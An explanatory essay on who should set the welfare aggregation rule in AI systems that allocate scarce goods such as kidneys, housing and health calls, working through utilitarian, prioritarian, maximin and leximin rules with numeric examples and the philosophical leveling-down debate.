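# Who should set the welfare rule in an AI system that allocates scarce goods: operators, designers or regulators

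## What an AI allocator decides, and who could set its rule

An AI allocator is software that ranks people for a scarce good or assigns the good to them. The good might be a donated organ, a place in supported housing or a delivery of surplus food, and the software can range from a fixed points formula to a large language model. *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (Das, 2021) limits the subject to goods that society controls and has chosen not to leave to the market. Since people can't buy priority for these goods, a rule has to determine who comes first.

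The US system for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, for example, gives each candidate a score for expected survival after a transplant and each kidney a score for how long it is likely to last. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system, explains in its guide to the survival score that the fifth of kidneys expected to last longest go first to the fifth of candidates with the best expected survival. Within each group of candidates, the order depends on points for time waited, being hard to match, a close tissue match with the donor, being a child, and other factors. Candidates in the top fifth tend to be younger, though some are in their early to mid-fifties, and diabetes usually worsens a candidate's survival score.

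Suppose this formula puts a woman of 30 ahead of a man of 68 for one of the best kidneys. Whoever wrote the formula has judged that her likely extra years outweigh what he loses by waiting. A formula that counted only time on dialysis might reverse both the order and the judgement. A lottery would also be a judgement, since it treats a gain of twenty years and a gain of four as equally good claims. Any ordering weighs one candidate's gain against another's, even if its author never thought of it that way.

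The weights in an allocation rule can be hard to infer from who receives the goods. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, studied the official ranking of households for PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico. They estimated how much each household gained from the programme in consumption, child health and school attendance, then looked for the weights on different kinds of household that best fitted the ranking. The best fit gave indigenous households a weight 11.7% lower than other households. They were nonetheless more likely to get the programme because they gained so much more from it, and with equal weights they would have ranked higher still. Looking only at who got the money would therefore suggest the opposite preference. The estimate depends on which outcomes the analysts chose to count, and the weights that fit a ranking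 need not be the ones its makers had in mind.

### The rules on offer

Welfare is how well a person's life goes, measured on whatever scale the allocator uses, such as expected years of healthy life. An aggregation rule turns everyone's welfare into one ranking of the possible allocations. Four such rules matter here.

- The utilitarian rule: choose the allocation with the largest sum of welfare. It goes back to Jeremy Bentham, and under it a year of healthy life counts the same whoever gets it.
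- The prioritarian rule: choose the largest sum after giving a gain more weight the worse off its recipient is. The philosopher Derek Parfit is its best-known source.
- Maximin: choose the allocation whose worst-off person is best off. Economists took it from John Rawls's theory of justice.
- Leximin: maximin with ties broken by the second worst-off person, then the third, and so on. Rawls turned to this version where maximin alone leaves a tie.

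Parfit gives people priority because they are badly off, and to the extent that they are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, their position relative to better-off people is irrelevant to this view. This matters for the leveling-down argument.

Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, described a case in which the rules give different answers. A doctor has two patients critically ill with pneumonia and enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy. The other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The utilitarian rule gives the dose to the healthy patient, who gains far more. Maximin, as Harsanyi applied it, gives the dose to the cancer patient, who is worse off. A prioritarian could choose either patient, depending on how much extra weight the cancer patient's months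 receive. Harsanyi, a utilitarian, thought the maximin answer was bad enough to justify rejecting the theory behind it.

Rawls did not accept the case as a test. He replied in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin "is a macro not a micro principle" and that nobody should use it to tell a doctor how to treat patients. His own version, the difference principle, judges institutions by how they serve the least advantaged. It applies to social primary goods, the all-purpose means such as income and wealth that people need whatever their aims, and not to welfare. It governs the "basic structure" of society, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* describes as the constitution, the system of property and economic exchange, and the norms of the family.

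In a postscript, Harsanyi objected that a whole country also has to choose between sending scarce medical staff to the patients who would benefit most and sending them to the most hopelessly sick, and he asked at what number of people the moral principles were supposed to change. This is a fair objection to the appeal to scale, but a weaker one to the point about primary goods. A rule that applies maximin to years of healthy life is Rawlsian only in name, and a designer who uses it will have to defend it without relying on Rawls's arguments.

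Institutions that allocate organs and hospital beds have mostly used plainer principles. Das, following the political theorist Jon Elster, lists three that depend on individual welfare: give the good to whoever has the greatest need, whoever will end up best off, or whoever gains most. When there is a single indivisible good, "gains most" is equivalent to the utilitarian rule, and "greatest need" is close to maximin. "Ends up best off" matches none of the four rules. It can give a place at an elite school to a gifted child who would have done just as well elsewhere. The American survival score for kidneys leans toward this principle, because it predicts how long a candidate will live with a transplant but not how long the same candidate would live without one.

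### The operator, the designer, the regulator and the recipient

The operator is the organisation or staff member who runs an allocator and can adjust it, such as a hospital, a housing office or a caseworker. A software firm would call this party the end user. The designer builds the allocator and sets its objective, data and default settings. The regulator is a public body with authority to set binding rules for it. The recipient is the person who may get the good or go without.

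Operators and recipients are usually different people, so an operator's autonomy usually can't justify letting them set the rule. When someone tells a booking program to find the cheap flight instead of the quick one, they are the one who will take the longer journey, and respect for their autonomy is reason enough to obey. A housing officer who sets an allocator to favour the worst off is deciding whether other people get a home, and her right to run her own life doesn't entitle her to that power. She may have a claim to it because she knows the applicants well or because an elected council gave her the job, but those are arguments from knowledge and authority, and they need their own defence. The exception is a group that runs an allocator over its own goods, such as a housing co-operative that shares out its flats by a rule its members voted for. In that case autonomy gives some support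 for following the group's rule, at least for the members who voted in favour.

An AI allocator may also follow a rule that nobody chose. A language model that ranks patients will follow some pattern, whether or not its designer or operator picked one. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had twenty models hand out tasks to a simulated community. They counted each task received as welfare for the recipient and measured efficiency as successful work per unit of cost. On a scale where 1 means equal shares for all, the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while random assignment scored 0.82. Shi and colleagues call this a utilitarian lean, though the label fits loosely because the models favoured the group's output, not the sum of what recipients got. Still, the models clearly concentrated tasks on strong performers without being instructed to.

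Experiments on kidney allocation give less consistent results. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) presented several models with pairs of imaginary patients and compared their choices with those of human participants. When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking habits, the models mostly sided with the human majority. When they differed only in number of dependents, the models split, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer. The models seldom chose to flip a coin, even when they had the option. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested twelve models on cases where one patient's drinking, smoking, drug use or diet may have contributed to the illness. The models rated that patient's responsibility for the behaviour about as high as people did, at 4.43 against 4.42 on a five-point scale. Most people then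 gave the kidney to the less culpable patient, while the models defaulted to choosing at random.

Models almost never drew lots in one experiment and did so by default in the other, perhaps because the models and vignettes differed. But a hospital that installed a language model without testing it on cases like its own would not know what allocation rule the model would follow.

### Whose goals the allocator serves

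*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system has direct alignment when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whatever it does to anyone else. It has social alignment when its goals fit those of society at large, which means that the welfare of every person it affects has to count. One of the paper's examples of direct alignment without social alignment is a recommendation system that a developer builds to keep people on a social network. The system works, but political polarisation rises and the developer carries on.

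"Operator" can mean whoever creates, runs and controls the system. For an allocator, it is better to treat the designer separately, because a housing office that buys its software did not write the objective. The office may want flats filled quickly, while the vendor has tuned the product to reduce complaints. In that case, it is not obvious whose goals "direct alignment" refers to.

Nearly everything an allocator does affects outsiders, whereas for most software such effects are a side issue. A housing allocator that fills flats fast by favouring applicants with tidy paperwork may serve the office perfectly while harming families who never agreed to the arrangement. Direct alignment is therefore very weak evidence that an allocator is any good.

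Social alignment requires attention to everybody's welfare, but it does not settle which welfare rule to use. The utilitarian rule and maximin both meet the requirement, and Korinek and Balwit give both as examples of how a society might rank its options. They also concede that societies seldom have a complete ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that, under conditions that look mild, no method of combining individual rankings is sure to produce a consistent social one unless a single person dictates it. Korinek and Balwit therefore work with a more modest standard, that a socially aligned system must not contradict the preferences on which there is general agreement. People broadly agree that saving lives is good and that active discrimination against minorities is wrong, but not on whether the woman of 30 should go ahead of the man of 68, so somebody still has to choose between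 them.

Who should set the rule is a separate question from which rule is right. Korinek and Balwit imagine a perfectly altruistic operator who cares about everyone affected. This operator would solve the social alignment problem until the operator misread what society wants or society changed its mind, at which point "the supposed altruist would become a dictator". A transplant surgeon might have the best argument for the prioritarian rule and still have no right to impose it on patients who cannot remove her, while a health ministry with every right to set the rule might choose a poor one. Arguments about welfare and fairness can show that a rule is right, but showing that someone is entitled to set it takes arguments about authority, knowledge, conflicts of interest and what happens when that person gets it wrong.

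### Three choices in one

People talk about setting the welfare rule as though it were a single act. It contains three choices, and different parties could make them.

Someone has to choose the welfare scale, meaning what the allocator measures and in what units, and the aggregation rule. If that rule is prioritarian, someone also has to choose the strength of priority, which is how fast the weight of a gain falls as its recipient's welfare rises. A single number, the priority parameter γ (gamma), can express this strength. At zero the rule is utilitarian, and higher values favour the worse off more. Two hospitals with the same scale and prioritarian rule can still treat different patients because one has set γ higher.

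The scale gets the least attention of the three, perhaps because it looks technical. Das notes that the scales in use are all proxies. Medicine often uses the quality-adjusted life year, which counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Liver transplant programs use a disease severity score, and American homelessness services have used a vulnerability questionnaire whose validity is in some doubt. Swapping one proxy for another can reorder the queue even if the rule stays the same. Björkegren and colleagues found that a PROGRESA official should have put richer households first if they cared only about schooling, but indigenous households first if they cared only about health.

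Harsanyi's two patients show how much the choice of scale can matter. He took it as obvious that the cancer patient was worse off, which is fair if we judge by their condition before treatment. But suppose the allocator counts remaining years of life, and whoever doesn't get the dose dies. One patient then has no years left whoever gets the dose, so the two choices tie under maximin. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the survivors, who would have decades left in one case and months in the other. It therefore gives the dose to the healthy patient, as the utilitarian rule would. If a regulator required leximin but let the hospital choose the scale, the hospital could still decide which patient gets the dose.

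## What the three rules do with the same options

Suppose everyone has agreed on a welfare scale, so that each possible allocation comes with a list of numbers, one per person. Each rule gives every list a score, and the highest score wins. If w stands for one person's welfare, the scores are:

- Utilitarian: the sum of every w.
- Prioritarian: the sum of every w^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or of the natural logarithm of every w when γ = 1.
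- Maximin: the smallest w.

The prioritarian formula comes from the economist Anthony Atkinson and is one of many. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, count a rule as prioritarian if it sums a strictly increasing, strictly concave transformation of each person's welfare, so that every gain counts, but counts less the better off its recipient is. In Atkinson's version, a small gain to a person at welfare level w counts in proportion to 1/w^γ. A small gain to a person at 10 therefore counts five times as much as the same gain to a person at 50 when γ = 1, and twenty-five times as much when γ = 2. The scores are negative when γ is above 1, but only their order matters.

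The notation varies between papers, which could confuse a buyer of such software. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2022) uses α for the parameter called γ here, so a setting of 0 means the plain sum. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) uses p, which equals 1−γ, so a setting of 0 means γ = 1. In that case, the best allocation is the one with the largest product of everyone's welfare, which economists call Nash welfare.

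### Three people, three allocations

Ada, Ben and Cleo would have welfare of 10, 50 and 90 under allocation P; 20, 50 and 70 under Q; and 25, 30 and 40 under R. Each row below gives the scores under one rule.

| Rule | P | Q | R | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (γ = 0) | 150 | 140 | 95 | P |
| Prioritarian, γ = 0.4 | 48.86 | 48.81 | 39.57 | P |
| Prioritarian, γ = 0.5 | 39.44 | 39.82 | 33.60 | Q |
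| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 10.71 | 11.16 | 10.31 | Q |
| Prioritarian, γ = 3 | −0.00526 | −0.00155 | −0.00167 | Q |
| Prioritarian, γ = 4 | −0.000336 | −0.0000453 | −0.0000389 | R |
| Maximin | 10 | 20 | 25 | R |

At γ = 0.5 the formula is just twice the sum of the square roots. Moving from P to Q gives Ada 10 and costs Cleo 20. The utilitarian rule rejects that trade, and the prioritarian rule accepts it once γ passes about 0.41. Moving from Q to R gives Ada another 5, at a cost of 20 to Ben and 30 to Cleo. The prioritarian rule accepts that too, but only above about 3.4. Maximin accepts both. (Neither move is leveling down, since Ada gains each time.)

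Each of the three allocations is therefore the prioritarian choice for some value of γ, so a regulator who requires "a prioritarian rule" without specifying γ rules out none of them.

γ determines how much welfare a rule would let one of two equally well-off people lose so that the other could gain without limit. At γ = 1 or below, a large enough gain to one justifies almost any loss to the other. At γ = 2, no gain justifies taking more than half of the other person's welfare, and at γ = 3 the limit is about 29%. People who find γ meaningless may still have a view about what that limit should be.

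As γ grows, the family approaches maximin. Above γ = 1, the best allocation is the one with the smallest sum of 1/w^(γ−1). Nobody in R is below 25, so R's sum is at most three times 1/25^(γ−1). In Q, Ada's term alone is 1/20^(γ−1). Once 1.25^(γ−1) exceeds 3, just below γ = 6, R is better whatever Ben and Cleo have in Q. The same argument applies to any two allocations whose worst-off people are at different levels, with the size of the group in place of 3. If the worst-off people are at the same level, their terms cancel and the comparison depends on the next worst-off, so in the limit ties break as they do under leximin.

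The form of the rule matters as well as its strength. Chen and Hooker describe a rule that gives special priority to everyone within a distance Δ of the worst-off person. They suggest that Δ may be easier to interpret than α, which seems right because Δ directly defines who counts as disadvantaged. But on these numbers the rule selects P for any Δ below 37.5 and R for any Δ above, and never selects Q. A constant γ is also an assumption, and *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026) instead lets the aversion to inequality change with the level of welfare. In its model of ventilator allocation, the most vulnerable patients get the machines when the supply relative to their share of the population is above a threshold.

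### Where the scale puts zero

Adding 100 to every number in the example shifts the scale's zero point, like switching from Celsius to kelvin, without changing anyone's life. P becomes (110, 150, 190) and Q becomes (120, 150, 170). At γ = 1, the rule ranks options by the product of their numbers. Q used to have the higher product, 70,000 to 45,000, but now P does, 3,135,000 to 3,060,000. P stays ahead until γ is about 1.5, and R doesn't win until γ is above 14.

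This happens because the Atkinson formula depends on ratios. In P, Cleo had nine times Ada's welfare before the shift and has less than twice as much after it, so the formula now gives Ada almost no extra weight. The utilitarian rule still selects P and maximin still selects R. Changing the unit, say from years to months, doesn't affect which option any of the three rules selects.

So whoever sets the zero point sets part of a prioritarian rule. Even if a regulator fixed γ at 1, a designer could still change the choice from Q to P by scoring the same questionnaire from 100 to 200 instead of 0 to 100.

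The remedy would be a meaningful zero point, but finding one is difficult. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, considers the usual candidate, a life that is neither worth living nor worth not living. Some lives might then fall below zero, where the Atkinson formula is either undefined or has perverse implications. At γ = 3, for instance, making such people even worse off counts as an improvement. Nebel concludes that we should reject the formula altogether.

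If an organ allocator counts remaining years of life, no one's total can be negative, but anyone who dies without an organ has a total of zero. At γ = 1 or above, the formula has no finite value at zero, so it can't rank allocations in which somebody dies, and that may be all of them. Counting whole lifespans avoids the problem, but then a man of 68 starts out better off than a woman of 30 because he has already lived longer. That view may be defensible, but adopting it is a large moral choice to make while fixing a numerical error.

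Resetting zero to the lowest level on offer in each decision is worse, because adding an option that nobody would take can change which of the others is chosen. Nebel imagines two equally miserable people, Ann and Bob. We can give each of them 1 unit, or give Bob alone 3. The options are then (1, 1) and (0, 3), and at γ = 0.5 the first scores higher. Suppose we add a third option that would make both of them 100 units worse off. Zero drops to that level, the original options become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the second now scores higher.

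Designers do rescale scores this way. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a language model drafts formulas for allocating phone calls from health workers. The user chooses whether to compare the drafts by the sum, the product or the minimum of their scores. Each score measures how well a draft meets one of the user's stated priorities, not the welfare of individuals. For some priorities, the system rescales the scores so that the worst draft in the batch gets 0 and the best gets 1. Adding another bad draft can therefore change how the others compare.

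The Kolm–Pollak rule, another prioritarian formula, needs no fixed zero. It sums −e^(−λw), where λ sets the strength of priority, and adding 100 to everyone's number doesn't change its ranking. But changing the unit can. If the numbers for Ada, Ben and Cleo are in years and λ is 0.01, the rule selects P. If someone converts the years to months without changing λ, it selects R. Nebel proposes treating λ as a quantity with its own unit, 0.01 per year, and converting it along with everything else, which works as long as someone records the unit.

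### Which comparisons between people each rule needs

All of this assumed that Ada's 20 and Ben's 20 mean the same thing. *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (Shilov, Elokda and colleagues, 2025) instead starts by establishing which comparisons between people are justified, then identifies which rules remain.

Maximin needs to compare levels, which means knowing that one person is worse off than another but not by how much. It would still choose R if every number in the example were replaced by its square root. The utilitarian rule needs to compare the sizes of gains and losses, but not levels. If the scale had missed 100 units for Ada in every allocation, adding them would still leave P with the highest sum, but Ada would no longer be the worst off under maximin. The Atkinson rule needs both kinds of comparison and a true zero. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*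 (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) includes a table matching rules to comparisons, which allows the full family only where it makes sense to say that one person is, for example, twice as satisfied as another.

Changing the scale can have the same effect as changing the rule. The utilitarian rule favours P when it sums the original numbers and Q when it sums their square roots, because summing square roots is the prioritarian rule at γ = 0.5. A designer who takes roots or logarithms of a need score to reduce the influence of a few extreme values, and then adds up the results, has adopted a prioritarian rule without saying so.

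An allocator that can compare welfare levels and gains but has no natural zero can still use a weighted mix of average welfare and the worst-off person's welfare, which is among the rules Shilov and colleagues permit in that case. With a weight k on the worst off and 1−k on the average, P wins for k below 0.25, Q between 0.25 and 0.75, and R above that. Adding 100 to everyone's welfare doesn't change these thresholds. The drawback is that only the worst-off person gets priority, and even the second worst-off counts only through the average.

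Sometimes a planner cannot make even this comparison. Shilov and colleagues give the example of farmers who share irrigation water but whose land and crops differ so much that no planner can say who would benefit more from an extra litre. If the planner can compare neither levels nor gains, no rule meets the basic conditions that Shilov and colleagues set. They therefore relax one condition by fixing a benchmark, such as no water at all. They then multiply together the farmers' gains over that benchmark, each raised to the power of that farmer's water rights. The farmers' unknown benefits per litre cancel out, and each farmer gets water in proportion to their rights.

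This does not apply directly to a single kidney. Patients who don't receive it gain nothing over the benchmark, so the product is zero whoever gets it. But the same algebra can divide chances of getting the kidney instead of litres, and with equal rights it gives every patient the same chance. A hospital that could not compare its patients at all would therefore have to use a lottery.

Someone also has to choose the benchmark, as with the zero point. For a road network, Shilov and colleagues suggest using the delays that drivers face with no traffic control. Suppose that without any allocation Ada and Ben would have 0 but Cleo would already have 60. The product of the gains over that benchmark is 15,000 for P and 10,000 for Q, so P ranks above Q. R is excluded because it would leave Cleo with less than 60.

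Few health or housing services are in the farmers' position. Years of life are comparable enough for most purposes, and a homeless family is worse off than a housed one on any sensible scale. Questionnaire answers are less reliable, partly because people can slant them to their advantage, as Shilov and colleagues warn about self-reported costs. If a city's need scores rank applicants roughly but don't measure how much each would gain, the city has better grounds for maximin than for maximizing the sum. The choice of rule then depends partly on the quality of the city's data, though people don't usually argue about it on that basis.

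### From the formula to a working system

Chen and Hooker set out three steps for building a welfare objective into an AI system. The first is to specify what the system hands out, who counts as a stakeholder, what the goals are, and what limits apply. The second is to define welfare for each stakeholder and choose the rule that combines it. The third is to build the model that makes the decisions.

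Every step involves moral choices. Chen and Hooker use the example of a bank that lends from a limited fund. They note that the stakeholders might include the bank, its shareholders and the community, but they count only the applicants for simplicity. In one version, an applicant's welfare is the size of the loan times the predicted chance of repaying it. In another, a correct approval is worth 0.75 to the applicant and a mistaken one is worth 0. The modellers chose these two figures themselves.

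They tested four rules (the sum, γ = 0.5, γ = 1 and maximin) on a German credit dataset of 1,000 people. Under the sum, older applicants got a larger share of what they asked for than younger ones, because the model rated them more likely to repay. At γ = 1 the gap narrowed, even though the system had no instruction to protect younger applicants, and the bank lent less overall. The test was small and used randomly generated loan requests, so it is better evidence that the choice of rule matters than of how large the effect would be in a real bank.

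The third step matters for anyone who wants to examine the rule later. A designer can train a model to predict outcomes and then apply the welfare rule to its predictions, or include welfare in the training itself, with a weight that sets how much it counts against accuracy. The first design lets an operator or auditor change γ and run the system again. The second builds γ into the trained model, where it is harder to examine or change, along with the weight, which is also a moral choice. In the loan case, when that weight was small, only γ = 1 and maximin narrowed the gap between age groups by much. For an allocator of scarce goods, the first design seems clearly better.

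When outcomes are uncertain, the system can either apply the rule to each person's expected welfare or apply it to each possible outcome and average the scores. This choice is easy to miss because it looks like a programming detail. Suppose there are two patients and one dose, and whoever gets the dose has a welfare of 25 while the other has 1. At γ = 1, averaging over outcomes gives a coin toss the same score as giving the dose to the first patient, about 3.22. Applying the rule to expected welfare gives the coin toss a higher score, 5.13, because each patient's expected welfare is 13.

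Recent papers on allocation and AI tools differ on whether to score expected welfare or the outcomes people actually get. *Fair Prophets* (2026), which studies goods that arrive one at a time, sets out a version that scores expected welfare, while *When to Ask a Question* (2026), on generative AI tools, scores outcomes. As a rule of thumb, Kim and colleagues suggest scoring outcomes when a single run matters, and expected totals when the system runs many times and benefits add up. By that test, a weekly round of phone calls could use expected totals, but organ allocation would score outcomes, because a patient who loses the toss may die before the next one.

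### A check that an operator can run

An operator can find out how much the choice of welfare rule matters without deciding which rule is right. They can run the allocator on a batch of past cases at several values of γ (say 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4) and under maximin, then list who gains and who loses each time the allocation changes, which is a short list for Ada, Ben and Cleo.

| Change | Where it happens | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
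|---|---|---|---|---|
| P to Q | γ of about 0.41 | +10 | 0 | −20 |
| Q to R | γ of about 3.4 | +5 | −20 | −30 |

If everyone with a say wants a γ between 0.5 and 3, they don't need to agree on an exact value, because Q ranks first throughout that range. If some want 3 and others 4, the second row shows that they disagree about whether 5 more for Ada is worth taking 50 from the other two. The same list could help a regulator decide what range of γ to allow. The exercise is worth repeating with a different zero point, because an allocation that ranks first for every reasonable γ may not rank first after that change.

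Kim and colleagues automate a version of this check. Their method looks for a small set of policies such that, for every setting from the sum to the minimum, at least one policy does nearly as well as possible. They tried it on data from ARMMAN, an Indian charity that sends health messages to mothers by phone and can offer only some of them a call from a health worker each week. A single policy reached about 92% of the best attainable score at every setting. In a simulation of disaster relief, a single policy reached only 71%, and four policies were needed to get above 99%.

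A dispute about γ would therefore have mattered far more in the disaster case. But two policies can both score well and still give the calls to different people. The three policies that Kim and colleagues charted for the charity distributed the benefits differently across age and education groups, so the operator's list should name the people or groups affected as well as the totals.

It should also cover groups that nobody thought to mention. In one of the tests by Verma and colleagues, also on ARMMAN data, an earlier language-model system was told to prioritise people on low incomes. They benefited more, but highly educated people benefited less, a side effect the user had not asked for and might never have noticed. When Verma and colleagues told their own system to avoid such shifts as well, its measure of unintended change fell from 0.316 to 0.099, and the groups it was meant to favour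 did slightly better than before.

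## Which rules survive the leveling-down argument

An operator's list of winners and losers shows where the rules disagree, but not whether any of them is mistaken. The leveling-down argument from philosophy might show that. Leveling down means reducing inequality by making the better off worse off while nobody gains. Most people would think a rule that recommended this was mistaken. It is harder to say whether anyone who values equality must see something good in it.

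### Equality and priority

Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful handicap. The family could move to the city, where the second child would get special treatment, or to the suburbs, where the first would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburbs than the other would from the city. Nagel nevertheless thought it was more urgent to help the second child, and he called this an egalitarian judgement. Parfit saw that two separate beliefs could support it. The parent might object to the gap between the children, or might think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone badly off. On the second belief, helping the handicapped child would be just as urgent if he had no sibling.

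People can object to the gap in two ways. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians think we should sometimes aim for equality, but only for some other reason, usually that anything else would be unjust. They don't object to an inequality that nobody caused and nobody could have prevented.

Parfit separates the two views with an example he calls the Divided World. Half of humanity lives on each side of the Atlantic, which nobody has crossed, and neither half knows the other exists. Either one half is at 100 and the other at 200, or everyone is at 140. The unequal world has the higher average, but we might still think it worse. A telic egalitarian has a reason to think so, because on that view inequality is bad even if it harms nobody. The reason can't be envy or domination, since the two groups never meet, or injustice, since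 nobody did anything wrong.

Telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, so they must accept that ending it is an improvement in one way, however it ends. Suppose half of a population is blind, and then the other half loses its sight too, which does nothing to help those who were already blind. Telic egalitarians can call this a catastrophe overall, but they have to concede that it is in one way a change for the better. Many people find that impossible to believe. Parfit named this the Levelling Down Objection, and he thought it had great force but was not decisive.

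Parfit's alternative is the Priority View, the idea behind the prioritarian rule. He uses an analogy with altitude to explain why relative position doesn't matter on this view. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. If the sighted go blind, nobody benefits, so a prioritarian sees nothing good in it.

The Priority View can also explain a preference for the equal version of the Divided World. The people at 100 gain 40 and the people at 200 lose 60, but each unit of the gain counts for more than each unit of the loss. With the Atkinson formula and these numbers, the equal world scores higher only when γ is above about 1.2, so a prioritarian who set γ at 1 would keep the unequal one. Parfit's view does not specify how much priority the worse off should get. He thought people would have to use their judgement.

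### The test on three people

Under allocation R, Ada, Ben and Cleo had 25, 30 and 40. Suppose the system could also give all three 25. Ben would lose 5, Cleo would lose 15 and Ada would gain nothing. The last row of the table uses the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same and approaches 1 when one person has everything.

| Rule | (25, 30, 40) | (25, 25, 25) | Leveling down |
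|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 95 | 75 | Rejects |
| Prioritarian, γ = 1 | 10.31 | 9.66 | Rejects |
| Leximin | 25, then 30 | 25, then 25 | Rejects |
| Maximin | 25 | 25 | Indifferent |
| Lowest Gini coefficient | 0.105 | 0 | Prefers |

The prioritarian result holds for every γ, because anyone's gain raises the score, so a change that only takes welfare away must lower it. The result also holds if the zero point moves, as long as everyone's welfare number stays positive.

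An allocator could run into maximin ties like this one all the time. Ten patients who each need the same kidney to survive would tie, as Harsanyi's two patients did when the allocator counted remaining years of life. Throwing the kidney away also ties, so plain maximin ranks all eleven options equally. The software still has to return one of them, which may be the first it finds or the cheapest. Leximin breaks the tie in favour of using the kidney.

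Rawls was unclear about ties of this kind, as Parfit shows in an appendix. In one passage Rawls prefers equal shares unless both people can gain. In his diagram of the same case, he treats the equal and unequal outcomes as equally good. A few pages later he calls his principle compatible with efficiency, which implies that the outcome where one person gains is better. Parfit takes the last of these to be Rawls's real view, because people choosing principles without knowing their own place in society would want any gain that made nobody worse off, since they might be the ones who got it. Anyone who wants a maximin rule for an allocator therefore has good reason to choose leximin.

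A designer is probably more likely to add an inequality penalty to a welfare score than to minimise inequality alone. Suppose the score is average welfare minus c times the gap between the best off and the worst off. R has an average of 31.7 and a gap of 15, so leaving everyone at 25 scores higher than R once c is above 0.44. In a larger group, a much smaller c can favour leveling down. If one person out of a hundred is best off, taking a unit of welfare from that person lowers the average by 0.01 and narrows the gap by 1, which raises the score whenever c is above 0.01.

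Parfit calls people who would accept such a trade Strong Egalitarians. They think inequality can make an outcome worse on balance even when it is worse for nobody. Moderates would refuse the trade because they think that in such cases the benefit to the better off always outweighs the inequality. A designer who picks c may be choosing between these positions without knowing it. Some formulas always fit the Moderate view. For example, average welfare multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient never rises when someone loses and nobody gains. It gives 28.3 for R and 25 for the leveled allocation.

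The test also assumes that the numbers include everything that matters to the three people. Inequality can cause envy and conflict, as Parfit notes, and it can put some people in the power of others. If Cleo's advantage lets her push Ada around, Ada's welfare under R may be below 25, and taking something from Cleo might help Ada. A scale in years of life would miss this. The remedy is a better scale rather than a general preference for equal numbers, which would also favour leveling down where Ada gains nothing.

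### Whether anything is good about leveling down

In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin accepts that a world where everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world where only some are, a conclusion others find unbelievable. He thinks it is unfair for some to be blind while others can see. He would not blind anybody, and writes that equality "is not all that matters" but that "it matters some."

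Temkin thinks the leveling-down objection gets its force from a principle he calls the Slogan: one situation can't be worse than another in any respect if there is nobody for whom it is worse in any respect. In one of his counterexamples, the most evil murderers fare better in the afterlife than the saints. This may be bad for no one, since the saints might even be happy for them, but most people would still see something bad in it. In another, one generation has children straight away and uses up its resources, when it could have waited a few years and given its children better lives. The children it would have had later are different people, so the hasty policy is worse for nobody, yet it seems clearly worse. If the Slogan fails in these cases, nobody can rely on it to dismiss equality.

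Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, replies that the objection doesn't depend on the Slogan. Someone can think it good that wrongdoers get what they deserve, even if this benefits nobody, and still see nothing good in a misfortune that makes everyone equally badly off. That seems right, but the objection then rests on a direct judgement about leveling down that Temkin doesn't share. They disagree about whether leveling down is good in any way, but neither thinks it would be better on balance. Parfit insists that a moral theory has to get the reasons right as well as the verdict, which is fair, but the verdict is most of what matters to someone configuring an allocator.

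Subramanian (2011), in *Are egalitarians really vulnerable to the Levelling-Down Objection and the Divided World*, thinks that egalitarians need not concede that leveling down is better in any respect. Subramanian's egalitarian ranks distributions in only two cases. If two have the same total, the more equal one is better, and if both are perfectly equal, the larger one is better. A move from (10, 100) to (10, 10) fits neither case, so this egalitarian doesn't rank the two distributions. The position is coherent, but an allocator can't run on a rule that leaves so many of its options unranked. It needs a further principle, and the obvious one is that a loss to some with no gain to anyone makes things worse.

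### Whether the objection applies to priority too

Persson (2011) argues that prioritarians face the objection too, though he doesn't think it is serious for either side. The survey article *Prioritarianism* (2014) quotes his reasoning. Leveling down removes the benefits that made some people better off than others. On the Priority View, these benefits have the least moral value, so the average value of the remaining benefits rises. The arithmetic is correct. At γ = 0.5, R has a prioritarian score of 33.6 from 95 units of welfare, or 0.354 per unit. With everyone at 25, the score is 30 from 75 units, or 0.4 per unit.

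It is much less clear that a prioritarian has to care about this average. *Prioritarianism and the Levelling Down Objection* (Porter 2011) identifies the assumption the argument depends on, that anyone indifferent to changes in the average value must also be indifferent to changes in the overall value. This assumption looks wrong. A shop that stops selling its cheapest goods will raise its average price but take in less money, and the owner can care about the takings without caring about the average. Persson's point is still a useful warning about reporting, because a designer who measured an allocator's efficiency as weighted benefit per unit of welfare would see the figure improve under leveling down.

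Temkin reports another argument of Persson's. Suppose we can give the same benefit to a badly off person or to a well-off one. Most prioritarians think the outcome is better if the badly off person gets it, although the total benefit is the same. They therefore judge outcomes by something besides how much people benefit, and Temkin concludes that they can't consistently reject equality on that ground. This counts against any prioritarian who relies on the Slogan, but not against Parfit, who doesn't use it. It also gives no prioritarian a reason to welcome a change that helps nobody.

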